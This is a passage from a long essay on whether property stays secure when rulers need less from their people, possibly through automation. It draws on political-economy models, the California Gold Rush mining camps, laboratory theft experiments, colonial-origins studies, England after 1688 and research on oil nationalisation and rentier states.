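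This protection works better against a single seizure than against a general one. Suppose 100 owners have identical assets and together pay 3,000 a year in tax. If the ruler seizes one asset, the other 99 owners can cancel his gain by reducing their payments by only 2.4%. If he seizes all 100, no owners are left to reduce their payments. He gives up 3,000 a year in tax and receives 10,000 from the assets, though he would receive only 2,000 if he managed them badly. Fear of setting a precedent, which some people expect would also restrain AI systems, therefore works only if the ruler still needs something from the people who would be next. In this example, he would need them to finance or build new assets.

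How long a ruler expects to stay in power matters less here than in Olson's theory. Suppose a ruler could strip an asset and sell the parts for 200. A secure ruler would rather leave it with its owner and collect taxes, which are worth 600 to him. If he has a 20% chance of losing power each year, the taxes are worth only 96 to him, so he strips the asset. A long horizon protects the owner because seizure brings quick money and taxation brings more later. When AI runs the asset well, seizure brings more money than taxation every year, so a patient ruler has at least as much reason to seize it as an impatient one.

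The ruler could also take most of the asset's value through tax, without seizing it. Once the owner does no work, a higher tax can't make her work less, so the ruler could raise it from 30 to 90 a year. Her income would fall from 70 a year to 10, and the value of her claim from 1,400 to 200, though she would still have the title. Only her ability to move the asset abroad, or the ruler's need for her to invest again, would still protect her.

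The result depends mostly on the gap between 100 and 20, which AI might not close. Most shareholders already let hired managers run their companies, and a government could hire the same people. If state companies do badly, part of the reason may be that politicians want them to hold down prices, give jobs to supporters or keep failing plants open. More capable machines wouldn't remove those motives. But the state doesn't have to match the private owner's yield for the ruler to gain from seizure. If he loses nothing from a damaged reputation, he gains once the asset would yield more than 30 a year in his hands.

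The example also leaves out the cost of using force. Owners may resist, officials may refuse to evict them, and a foreign government may retaliate. The ruler does not use force if he expects this to cost him more than 1,400 in total. Obedient machines would lower that cost.

### Protection for allies only

A ruler may not need to convince every owner that property is safe. In *The Politics of Property Rights*, Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003) developed a theory of governments that enforce property rights selectively, as a private benefit for chosen owners. They tested it on Mexico, where the dictator Porfirio Díaz built such a system between 1876 and 1911. Revolutions, civil wars and coups followed until 1929. According to the review essay *It's Not Personal, It's Strictly Business*, Haber and his coauthors wanted to show that this instability did not cause economic stagnation.

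They argue that a third party can make a government's promise to a few owners credible. In this arrangement, which they call "vertical political integration", the favoured owners share their profits with people whose support the government needs, such as generals or regional leaders. If the government seizes the owners' property, these partners lose income too, and they have the power to retaliate. The arrangement can survive a change of government because the new rulers often need the same partners.

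Suppose the owner in the earlier example pays a general 20 a year out of the 70 she has left after tax. If the ruler seizes the asset, the general loses his 20 and may withdraw his troops. If the seized asset yields only 20, the ruler has to give the general all of it to compensate him. If it yields 100, the ruler can pay the general 30 and keep 70, which is more than the 30 he collected in tax. Better management therefore helps the ruler buy off the owner's protector. The general might still refuse, because a ruler who has just broken a promise to the owner could later break one to him.

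This mechanism depends on a few people whose cooperation the ruler can't do without, rather than on most people's labour. Generals have that position because soldiers obey them, and they could lose it if robots replaced the soldiers. The people who supplied or controlled the robots might then become the partners worth paying. Large owners with connections to them could have secure property even if ordinary savers did not.

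Ordinary savers would gain some protection if they held shares in the same companies as the favoured owners, but only if the government couldn't treat the two groups differently. Argentina treated them differently at YPF, where it paid Repsol but not the smaller shareholders.

### The threat of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied another restraint on those in power, the risk that the rest of the population might overthrow them. Their paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would probably use it to tax them, because this made a promise of future redistribution credible.

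In their model, a rich minority holds power at first, and the poor majority has a real chance to revolt only in some years. In such a year, the rich can offer money for that year or give everyone the vote permanently. Everyone pays the same tax rate and receives an equal share of the proceeds. People can also produce things untaxed at home, though less efficiently than in the market. If taxes are too high, they all produce at home and the state collects nothing.

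To illustrate the threat of revolt, suppose that 80% of people are poor with an income of 50, and 20% are rich with 300, so the average is 100. Home production yields 60% as much as market production, which limits the tax rate to 40%. At that rate a poor person keeps 30 and receives a transfer of 40, for a total of 70. A revolt destroys half the economy and divides the rest among the poor, so each gets 62.5 a year. The poor therefore prefer a revolt to receiving no transfer, but they prefer democracy to a revolt.

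If the rich stay in power, they can pay the poor enough to reach 70 this year, but the poor know that the payments will stop as soon as revolt becomes hopeless again. If people value next year's income at 95% of this year's, transfers alone can prevent a revolt only if opportunities to revolt arise in more than about 60% of years. When opportunities are rarer, the rich can avoid a revolt only by granting the vote. A better-organised working class can thus delay democracy, because a frequent threat of revolt makes the rich more likely to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that this might explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

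The timing of reform is less clear than this account suggests. If the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, they may accept a payment this time, and the rich can put the reform off. Acemoglu and Robinson revised their analysis in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) identifies the corrected result as the original paper's first proposition, which covers the choice between payments and the vote.

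Historians and economists also dispute how well the model fits the past. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* supports it, noting that reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 elsewhere in Europe. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, as evidence that he acted from fear of rebellion. Acemoglu and Robinson accepted that changing values, rivalry within the elite and middle-class pressure probably also helped to widen the vote.

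In this model, the poor get their bargaining power from their ability to revolt, not to strike. The crucial assumption is that a revolt always succeeds if attempted at the right moment. If obedient machines could defeat any revolt, every year would resemble the years without a threat, when the rich transfer nothing. People who had lost their wages would then depend on an elite that had no reason to pay them.

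Owners would face the opposite danger if the majority kept its power. Taxes in the model stop at 40% only because people can turn to home production. If robots made the taxed economy so productive that home production yielded just 5% as much, the limit would rise to 95%. With the same pre-tax incomes as before, a rich person with 300 would end up with 110, and a poor person with 97.5. If owners could move their capital abroad, the limit would fall part of the way back, unless other countries taxed capital just as heavily.

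The model also assumes that once the rich have granted the vote, they can't take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledged that coups happen, but thought it difficult to exclude people who had already formed political parties. Their later article, *Theory of Political Transitions*, cites many Latin American coups that aimed to reduce redistribution. If AI permanently removed the threat of revolt, withdrawing the vote would become much easier. The vote would then be a credible commitment only if something else stopped the elite from withdrawing it, such as voters' control over the machines that did the policing.

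## Property without a state: gold camps and experiments

Hobbes and Bentham expected property to disappear wherever no common power enforced it. The California Gold Rush is a well-known test of this view, because thousands of armed strangers dug for gold on land where no government applied mining law. They soon made rules about who could dig where, and mostly followed them. Economists have since studied similar situations in the laboratory by letting people produce, trade and steal without police.

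### Gold on land without a working law

In January 1848 a carpenter named James Marshall found gold at a sawmill he was building for John Sutter, a rancher in northern California. American troops had occupied California during the war with Mexico, and a few days after the discovery, the peace treaty made it United States territory. On 12 February the military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines and put no others in their place. Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, write that he apparently hadn't heard about the gold and wanted to protect landowners from people with mining claims.

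According to Umbeck's *The California Gold Rush* (1977), the miners were legally trespassers on federal land, but the government never evicted them, and Congress passed no law giving them titles until 1866. Mason could hardly have evicted them anyway. A soldier earned $7 a month and could hope to make far more in the gold fields. The number of troops in California fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848, because Mason discharged some men after the war and others deserted. He offered rewards of up to $500 for deserters and then threatened to arrest miners for trespassing unless they helped to catch them, but neither measure worked.

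Sutter's attempt to charge the miners shows that a claim was worth little if nobody would enforce it. He had promised a group of Native Californians $200 a year in goods if they respected his property, and he used this agreement to demand up to half of the gold that others found near the mill. Bunk, a history website, notes that the Nisenan people who made the agreement didn't live in the immediate area, and that American law barred private citizens from acquiring Native land. Mason refused to confirm Sutter's title, but the first miners still paid Sutter something. He later lowered his demand to a third, and gave it up after a party from Oregon refused to pay.

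At first, the miners had no exclusive claims. McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, tells of a man who struck gold while digging a hole for a tent pole and soon had some forty picks swinging around him. Umbeck found accounts of four or five men working within a circle six feet across. Miners spied on one another and hurried to rich spots, but Umbeck thought this probably wasted little effort at first, because rich deposits were so common. There was little violence, although nearly everyone carried a gun. New gold fields were so plentiful in 1848 that moving upstream was easier than fighting over someone else's hole.

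Between 5,000 and 10,000 people mined in the first year of the gold rush, but by the end of the second, 1849, California's population had reached about 107,000. As unclaimed gold land became scarce, miners began to divide it up.

### Rules made at miners' meetings

The earliest rules were customs. If a miner left his tools in a hole, others understood that he was coming back and left it alone. Formal rules followed when neighbours got in each other's way. Umbeck quotes a miner who described how this happened in a camp of about fifty men. Two of them were digging towards each other and argued about where one man's ground ended. Friends of one called a meeting for that evening, and the miners elected a chairman, marked out a district of about three miles by two, and fixed the size of a claim.

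The rules at Jackass Gulch were typical. A miner could hold one claim, no more than a hundred feet square, by occupying it. While there was too little water to work, he kept the claim by renewing a notice on it every ten days. Once there was enough water, he lost it if he stayed away for five days without a good excuse, such as illness. A jury of five settled disputes.

Clay and Wright collected the rules of 147 mining districts, and counted what the 52 earliest sets, from 1850 to 1852, contained:

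| Provision | Number of codes, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims a miner could occupy | 47 |
| Requirement to work the claim | 42 |
| Right to sell or transfer it | 36 |
| Procedure for disputes | 24 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Definition of an abandoned claim | 4 |

Miners based their rules partly on earlier ones. Clay and Wright cite nineteenth-century lawyers who recognised Spanish and Mexican mining law in the rule that a man acquired a mine by discovering it and kept it by working it. Midwestern settlers had also made similar agreements about public farmland before the government offered it for sale. The camps therefore show that people can maintain property without a state to enforce it, but not that people who had never known a state would have made the same rules.

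### Umbeck's explanation

Umbeck thought that miners created claims when exclusive rights became worth more than the cost of the time spent agreeing on rules and keeping trespassers out. This cost rises with the value of the land, because rich land attracts more thieves, but he assumed that it rises more slowly than the value itself. Suppose the cost is 10 plus a fifth of the land's value. Dividing land worth 5 would cost 11, so miners would leave it open, but they would divide land worth 50 because doing so would cost only 20. Claims would then appear once the land was worth more than 12.5, which fits the shift from open digging in 1848 to claims in 1849.

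He also found, in nearly 200 sets of camp rules, that miners had always set the rules by majority vote. He reasoned that the majority would win a fight if the men were "about equal in their abilities to shoot each other", so a vote gave the same result without bloodshed. At one rich river bar, newcomers came to outnumber the men who already held claims. They called a meeting and voted to reduce each claim to forty feet, and the holders had to accept it. The miners then chose plots in order of arrival until none were left, and many still got nothing.

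Equal strength also helps explain why individual miners left each other alone. If two armed men are equally likely to win a fight, the attack condition from the previous section implies that neither gains from attacking unless the claim is worth more than what he would lose by being shot.

Umbeck went further in a later book, arguing that the size of claims matched what miners would have won by fighting. In McDowell's summary, each man would fight for more land until the extra gold was worth less than the mining time he lost by fighting. Since everyone could foresee the result, they wrote it into the rules instead. McDowell reports an objection from Zerbe and Anderson that Americans almost never fought each other over claims. The miners said that their rules gave everyone an equal chance and stopped a few capitalists from taking over the diggings. McDowell adds that the harm of a gunfight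 can't be measured in hours of lost digging.

The lack of fighting is equally weak evidence for and against Umbeck's theory. The theory predicts that people won't fight when they know who would win, but men who thought the rules were fair wouldn't have fought either. His theory better explains the treatment of people whom the majority didn't regard as equals and often drove out by force.

Zerbe and Anderson attributed the rules to American beliefs about labour and majority rule. But McDowell found similar customs in modern gold rushes where few people could have known about California. Miners in the Brazilian rush of the 1980s, which involved more people and produced more gold than California's, also based claims on first possession and use. In such rushes, gold near the surface attracts crowds that a landowner can keep out only with armed guards day and night. The miners largely ignore the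 state and settle disputes among themselves, with little violence except between different tribes or ethnic groups. McDowell concludes that the location of the gold matters more than the miners' culture.

### How secure a claim was

Umbeck believed that these rules gave miners secure property. Miners spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices, some of which brought in nothing for months or years, and they bought and sold the best claims for thousands. Congress finally offered titles in 1866, but miners had acquired only four by 1867. He reasoned that they would have bought the titles if they had been anxious about losing their claims. Yearly gold production also hardly changed, at about $17.1 million in 1866 and $18.3 million in 1867.

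Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, found instead that the rules dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of holders. A claim-jumper took over a claim he considered abandoned, and this was the most common way to get one. Miners were racing to find a few very rich deposits, so they usually worked a claim only long enough to learn that it was poor. A man who held a claim one week might be looking for one to jump the next. Miners without claims could also vote at meetings, and they had no reason to let the first arrivals hold the whole district indefinitely.

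This made holders chronically insecure and led to much litigation. Most of the early codes required a miner to work his claim, but very few defined abandonment, so miners kept disputing whether someone who had been ill or short of water had given up his right. A holder who returned to find a stranger digging had to prove both that he had been there first and that he had followed the work rules. McDowell compares him to a customer in a crowded café, who can leave a coat on the chair for a few minutes but will lose the seat if she stays away too long.

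Umbeck and his critics were partly describing different things. The camps' rules protected a miner fairly well while he was digging, but protected him little once he stopped. A rentier could not have lived on such a claim, because he would have had to work it or pay someone else to. Shares, by contrast, pay their owner without requiring her to work, and they remain hers however long she ignores them.

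Larger investments also depended more on courts. Groups of miners formed companies to divert rivers and dig the gold out of the riverbed, which could take years and damage the work of others upstream and downstream. McDowell writes that these projects weren't self-regulating as small claims were, and that they led to many lawsuits. By then miners could use state courts. California had become a state in 1850, and an 1851 law directed judges to decide mining cases by the camps' own customs. So some of the ditches and sluices that Umbeck cited as evidence of security were built when the state was already there to enforce claims.

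Disputes over farmland in the same period were less peaceful. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, studied California's squatter wars of the 1850s and 1860s, when ownership of much of the land was uncertain. The two sides could have made contracts that courts would enforce, but they rarely did. Petach (2025), in *Property Rights and Violence*, links the price of fencing to violent deaths in the last years of the American frontier, especially in counties more divided over how to use the land. He found no such link with deaths from infectious disease. Peace in the gold camps is therefore poor evidence that people would peacefully settle disputes over land they want to keep for a lifetime.

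### People outside the agreement

The miners' equality didn't extend to everyone. According to Bunk, about half of those who first mined on the American River in 1848 were Indigenous, and many were women, who used traditional baskets to pan for gold. Others worked for white miners and traders. Some traders cheated them by weighing their gold against a false ounce, but by the autumn of 1848 competition for workers had raised their pay to about $20 a day. Umbeck notes that this equalled the average earnings of a white miner.

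Being useful as workers did not make Native Californians secure. ESCLH's *We the Miners* (2022), which describes a book by McDowell, reports that the white majority allowed its countrymen to massacre Native people. The camps were also not really stateless from the Native point of view. Umbeck found no evidence that federal troops interfered in disputes among miners, but the troops did fight Native people to protect settlers. The new state also reimbursed miners for what it regarded as defence against Native attacks. A government too weak to regulate the miners could still help them fight others, much as governments in the eastern United States had helped settlers take Native land.

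Foreigners' treatment depended on who profited from their presence. Some American miners valued Chileans and Cornishmen as partners because they knew more about mining, but the majority, who competed with foreigners for gold, expelled them from many diggings. In April 1850 the legislature charged foreign miners $20 a month for a licence. Merchants, who lost customers when foreign miners left, protested, as did newspaper editors. The legislature repealed the tax the following year but introduced a lower one of $3 a month in 1852.

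Umbeck's explanation of majority rule assumes that men are about equally effective in a fight. A group with a large advantage in weapons wouldn't need a majority. Neither would anyone who controlled police robots, and the people they outgunned might be in the position of the Native Californians, with no vote on rules that others enforced against them.

### Theft in the laboratory

Researchers can remove enforcement in an experiment and watch what happens. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, created a small economy in which participants could specialise in producing different goods and trade them, but could also freely take each other's goods. Only some groups developed property. In those groups, participants organised themselves, understood how much they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would be better off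 without theft, and kept to the agreement visibly enough for others to trust them. Kimbrough and his coauthors concluded that Hume was right to call property a convention.

Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a public demonstration of this kind of experiment. Some participants used a live chat to coax and scold each other into playing fair, while others laughed at how boldly people took things. Losing goods in a game is unpleasant but not frightening, and people who could lose their homes might be less willing to wait for a convention to develop.

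When experimenters let players in such games communicate, average theft fell by more than half and spending on private protection fell by about 70%. Communication reduced theft more than letting players set up common protection that everyone had to pay for. This gives some support to Hume's view, though a group that can reach agreement in a chat room is much smaller than a country.

Private protection has been less successful. In the experiment by Kimbrough and his coauthors, it tended to make people worse off on average. Another experiment let participants form groups and pool their resources, to test Nozick's idea that people without a state would join protective associations. They cooperated no more than participants who couldn't form groups, and may have fought more. One possible reason is that a group strong enough to defend its members is also strong enough to rob outsiders, as some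 gold camps did.

In the experiment reported in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, participants in five of six sessions developed a convention of "mutual taking" that the experimenters had not planned. Two people who wanted to trade would each take goods from the other, so the action the experimenters had thought of as theft became a way to exchange. Simple software agents matched human behaviour when the experimenters protected property, but they failed to predict mutual taking. The agents did not invent the convention themselves, but once the researchers gave it to them, they adopted it and behaved like the humans again.

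A society of agents based on language models would be harder to interpret. A language model learns from human writing, including Hobbes, Hume and many stories about thieves who get caught, and its designers describe its situation and goals in a prompt. If such agents stopped stealing, they might be responding to the incentives in the game or repeating what they had learned about how people behave. An experimenter could check by giving theft a neutral name, removing hints about fairness from the prompt, and making theft more or less profitable. Agents that still respected each other's holdings when theft was safe and profitable would be following a learned norm, which a different prompt or further training might change.

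Human participants also bring learned norms into the laboratory. *Security of Property as a Public Good* compares people in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States, and finds that those from countries with higher trust or perceived safety were more likely to refrain from theft at first. Experience within an experiment also matters. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* that participants who began without enforced property rights later had more trouble building long-distance trade between three villages. Some of the honesty in these games may therefore be a habit people acquired under working states, and it could weaken if those states stopped protecting property.

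Even people who begin by stealing may stop if they expect to need each other. Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, let participants give resources away, try to take them from others, and defend what they had. Many started by taking but shifted over time to giving, expecting others to give back later. Their resources rose and fell at different times, so someone with plenty now could expect to run short when another person had a surplus. Someone who never ran short would not have this reason to give.

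Poverty can undo this restraint. Four experiments with 1,000 British and American adults used a game in which players could cooperate or steal, and falling below a certain level of resources was especially harmful. Players below that level stole more, even when stealing lost them resources on average. This resembles the desperado effect that Grafen described in animals. Trust fell as the number of such players rose, mainly because more people had been robbed. Harsher punishment deterred theft somewhat, although the researchers had expected it not to.

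Some experiments also find that people can do well as a group without secure property. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) found that property rights had only a limited effect on how efficiently participants bargained. But efficiency measures the total gain, regardless of who gets it. If a stronger party took an owner's factory and ran it just as well, the economy would lose nothing, but the owner would lose everything she had invested in it.

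Laboratory experiments are not completely lawless either. Even when players respect each other's holdings without any police in the game, they rely on someone outside it. The experimenter decides what they can steal, prevents them from hitting each other, and pays them what they have earned at the end. A participant who loses all her goods in the game still keeps the property she owns outside it.

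Most of the successful groups were also small, and their members were similar in strength and useful to one another. A miner could meet everyone in his district, whereas a shareholder depends on thousands of strangers. Mutual usefulness can deter theft. Suppose one person makes bread, another makes cloth, and each gains 5 from every trade. The baker could steal cloth worth 8, but the weaver would then refuse to trade with him, and after two missed trades he would be worse off. If he bought a machine that made cloth as cheaply as he could trade for it, he would lose nothing when she stopped trading with him. Her cloth would then be safe only if she could fight back or someone else would defend her.

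## Statistical evidence on secure property and on states that live from oil

Economists and political scientists have used statistics to study property in whole countries instead of small groups. Some have asked whether a country grows richer when its state protects property. This matters because Olson's selfish ruler protects owners only to raise more revenue. Others have studied rulers who get most of their money from oil and so depend less on their people's work.

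### Settlers' deaths and modern incomes

Rich countries generally protect property better than poor ones, but it doesn't follow that protection made them rich. A rich country can afford better courts, and good schools might make a country both richer and better governed. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to separate cause from effect with what economists call an instrument, which is something that made property more or less secure in some countries but could not affect their incomes in any other way.

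Acemoglu and his coauthors used as their instrument the death rate among European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Europeans settled in large numbers where they expected to survive, as in New Zealand, and demanded the property rights and limits on government they knew from home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed many newcomers, few settled, and colonial powers more often built states to extract gold, crops and labour. The economists argued that both kinds of state outlasted colonial rule.

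The economists measured the security of property with scores from Political Risk Services, a company that rates countries for foreign investors. A score of 0 means the least protection against expropriation and 10 the most. Across 64 former colonies, settlers' death rates accounted for 27% of the variation in these scores. The economists then estimated how incomes varied with only the part of the score that the death rates predicted.

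The estimated effect of one more point of protection on the logarithm of income per person was 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16. This means that one more point multiplies income per person by e^0.94, or about 2.6, with a margin of error from roughly 1.9 to 3.5. Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile 7.8. If Nigeria's institutions had been as good as Chile's, its income could have increased as much as sevenfold in the long run, though Acemoglu and colleagues called this an upper bound.

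This reasoning fails if settlers' deaths are connected with modern incomes in some other way. For example, the same diseases might have kept countries poor by making their people ill. Acemoglu and his coauthors answered that adults who had grown up with malaria and yellow fever were largely immune to them, and that allowing for malaria reduced the estimate only to 0.69. Edward Glaeser and three colleagues raised a harder objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). They noted that settlers also brought skills and founded schools, so education might explain much of what Acemoglu and his coauthors attributed to secure property.

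David Albouy disputed the death rates themselves, objecting that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned another country's rate, sometimes on mistaken evidence. The figures also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who died of disease at much higher rates. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between death rates and expropriation risk became too weak to support a reliable estimate. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in a reply also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, objected that he had dropped almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had been inconsistent about which soldiers were on campaign. They also showed that limiting the influence of extreme values strengthened their result. That doesn't settle whether the rates assigned from other countries are right, so the size of the effect is less certain than the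 standard error suggests.

Even if the estimate is correct, owners can take only limited comfort from it. Many rulers kept extractive states going for generations although their countries stayed poor. Acemoglu and his coauthors suggested that one reason is that each member of a small elite gets a large share of whatever the elite extracts. A few people who controlled an automated economy would be in the same position. The protection that settlers won was also selective, since they often took their land from the people already there, as in California.

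### Protection from the state and protection of contracts

An owner can lose property to the state or to a private person who breaks a contract. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) tried to find out which danger does more economic harm, using a separate instrument for each. For protection against the state, they again used settlers' death rates. For contracts, they used the legal system that the coloniser had imposed, because countries with French law usually require more formal steps in court than countries with English law. The World Bank estimated that enforcing a simple commercial debt took 495 days in the Dominican Republic and 50 in New Zealand.

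Acemoglu and Johnson found that limits on government power had a large effect on income in 51 former colonies. Strengthening these limits by one standard deviation raised the logarithm of income by 1.9 standard deviations. After accounting for these limits, they found no clear effect of cumbersome courts. The first result depends partly on the death rates that Albouy criticised, but it was similar when Acemoglu and Johnson used population density in 1500 instead. Density isn't a perfect instrument either, since it could have affected later incomes through something other than limits on government.

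Acemoglu and Johnson attributed the difference to what people can do to protect themselves. A lender who doesn't trust the courts can charge more interest, or lend only to people who will want to borrow again. An investor who fears the government has no such remedy, because the government decides which contracts to enforce. The lender's remedies, like the weaver's refusal to trade with a baker who robbed her, depend on each side being useful to the other.

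Stock markets were an exception, since they were smaller where courts were cumbersome, even after allowing for the risk of expropriation. A shareholder usually can't choose a trustworthy debtor or demand collateral, so she needs both a government that won't expropriate companies and courts that make companies honour her rights.

### Squatters who became owners

Hidden differences can always distort comparisons between countries, but a land dispute near Buenos Aires allowed economists to compare neighbours. *Property Rights for the Poor* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2010) studies families who occupied a piece of land in a poor suburb in 1981. Three years later, a law expropriated the owners to give the occupants titles. Some owners accepted the government's compensation, and the squatters on their land became its legal owners. Other owners disputed the amount in Argentina's slow courts, so the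 families on their plots had to wait for titles.

This is a natural experiment, meaning that events outside the families' control divided them much as a lottery would have. Here, the division depended on whether the owner of a family's plot went to court. If the two groups were alike beforehand, later differences between them are probably due to the titles.

Surveys in 2003 and 2007 found that families with titles had invested substantially more in their houses and had smaller households and better-educated children. The families didn't earn more from work, and their access to credit improved little, although many economists had hoped that poor owners would borrow against their titles. People apparently invested because they expected to keep what they built. *Land Property Rights and Resource Allocation* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2011) reviewed other studies and found the same pattern of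 more investment without easier credit. In the countryside, clear rights also raised farm productivity and earnings.

Galiani and Schargrodsky returned to the suburb in *The Deregularization of Land Titles* (2016) and found that some titled plots had dropped out of formal registration, for instance because a family hadn't registered an inheritance or a sale. These families still possessed the land, but the register no longer showed who owned it.

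The experiment is good evidence that secure ownership encourages people to improve their homes. It is less reassuring for a rentier, because the government created the new titles by expropriating absent owners. Those owners received compensation, but several thought it too low and spent years in court. The democratic government that took office in 1983 had more to gain from the support of the many occupants than from that of a few landowners.

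### England after 1688

England's Glorious Revolution is the best-known example of a government that made its promises credible by accepting limits on its power. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the case in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings had demanded forced loans and repaid them late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million he owed to bankers. After William and Mary replaced James II in 1688–89, the crown could no longer raise taxes or suspend laws without Parliament, and judges became harder to dismiss. Many members of Parliament represented the kind of people who lent to the government, so they had good reason to make it repay.

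North and Weingast supported this account with figures on government borrowing. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s. Lenders were offering the government far more money at much lower interest, which suggests that they trusted it more.

Comparing one country before and after an event can't show what would have happened without it. The starting point also matters, because bankers had commonly charged Charles II about 10%, less than the government paid in the first years after the revolution. England was then fighting an expensive war against France, and lenders could not be sure that the new regime would survive.

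In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. The rates also tended to rise and fall with Dutch ones, so a general fall in borrowing costs explains part of what North and Weingast attributed to the new constitution. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that investors don't reward political reform quickly.

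In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), Gregory Clark studied private property instead of government debt. He collected returns on farmland and rent charges (fixed yearly payments secured on land) from 1540 to 1837. Even a 1% yearly risk of expropriation would raise a buyer's return on land from 5% to about 6%, because the land would sell for less. So if buyers had feared seizure under the Stuarts but not afterwards, returns should have fallen. Clark found no such drop and concluded that private property had been secure long before the revolution.

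Both findings can be true, because a king who cheated his bankers could still leave his subjects' farms alone. Landowners were more dangerous to provoke than bankers. The events of 1688 are better evidence of how governments come to repay their lenders than of how they come to protect property in general. Lenders had much of their influence because William needed loans to fight France. A government with enough income would have less reason to accept lenders' conditions.

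### When governments seize oil fields

Governments often seize oil companies' assets. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied seizures between 1960 and 2006 in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011). They found that governments were more likely to nationalise foreign oil assets when the oil price was high and when political institutions placed few limits on the ruler.

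The economists compared each country with itself in other years, so permanent features such as its religion or geography can't explain the connection with price. Most governments can't control the world price of oil, so a sudden rise works somewhat like an experiment. The comparison isn't perfect, because prices were high in the 1970s, when many former colonies wanted to control their own resources and encouraged one another to do so.

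The oil price matters even if the state runs the field badly. Suppose, for example, that a company can produce a barrel for $10 and the government takes half of its profit in tax. Producing the same barrel would cost the state $25.

| Price of a barrel | State's income from taxing the company | State's income after seizing the field |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $5 |
| $80 | $35 | $55 |

The state wastes $15 on every barrel it produces itself, but at any price above $40 it earns more than it would from the tax. A government with a reputation to lose, or one that has to pay compensation, would seize the oil only at a higher price. If the state could produce as cheaply as the company, seizure would bring in twice as much as the tax at every profitable price. Oil companies' skill therefore helps protect them from seizure, but less so as the price of oil rises.

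This finding is some of the most direct evidence on how owners would fare if their assets became far more profitable. It mostly concerns foreign companies, whose owners couldn't vote in the country concerned, and governments may treat their own citizens more carefully. But it gives little support to the idea that owners become safer as they contribute more to a country's income.

### Oil and democracy

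A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource and little from taxing its people's work. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea in 1970. He observed that governments receiving large payments from abroad could expand without taxing their citizens, and could afford to bribe some opponents and coerce others. Later writers summed up his idea as "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

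In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested this idea with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that states that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and past politics, and that this was also true outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments taxed little and spent generously, so people had less reason to demand a say in government. They also spent more on security forces. And because fewer of their people moved into industrial and service jobs, fewer developed the skills and organisations that help workers put pressure on a government.

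Ross relied largely on differences between countries. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and no statistical adjustment can cover all of them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following individual countries over time, in some cases since the nineteenth century. If oil causes dictatorship, a country should become less democratic after it starts to live from oil, or democratise more slowly than similar neighbours without oil. Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern over the long run, and some signs of the opposite.

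Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), and argued that it mixed two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled production in most poor countries and kept much of the profit. After the nationalisations of that decade, the money went to governments, and from then on oil made a move to democracy less likely. The objection is reasonable because Mahdavy's theory is about money that rulers can spend. But studying only the later period leaves fewer years of evidence, and much else changed in those years.

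Smith and Waldner reviewed several dozen studies and added their own research. They concluded that a political resource curse, if it exists at all, is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while outcomes have varied among those in Africa and Southeast Asia. Mexico and Indonesia, which had much oil and long-standing dictatorships, both became democracies around the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner suggested that oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

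Smith and Waldner also thought that the small principalities on the Gulf coast distort the statistics through survivorship bias. A sample of states that exist today leaves out rulers who lost their territories to others. If oil and foreign protection helped some small monarchies stay independent, the sample will include many oil-rich monarchies even if oil never turned a democracy into a dictatorship. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this, they no longer found evidence of an oil curse.

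These studies rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which any government stops sharing power once it no longer needs its people's taxes. They don't show that losing this need has no effect. Most of them also measure democracy rather than the security of property, and the two don't always go together. A dictator may protect his allies' fortunes, and a democratic majority may vote to tax the rich heavily.

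### Norway and Kuwait

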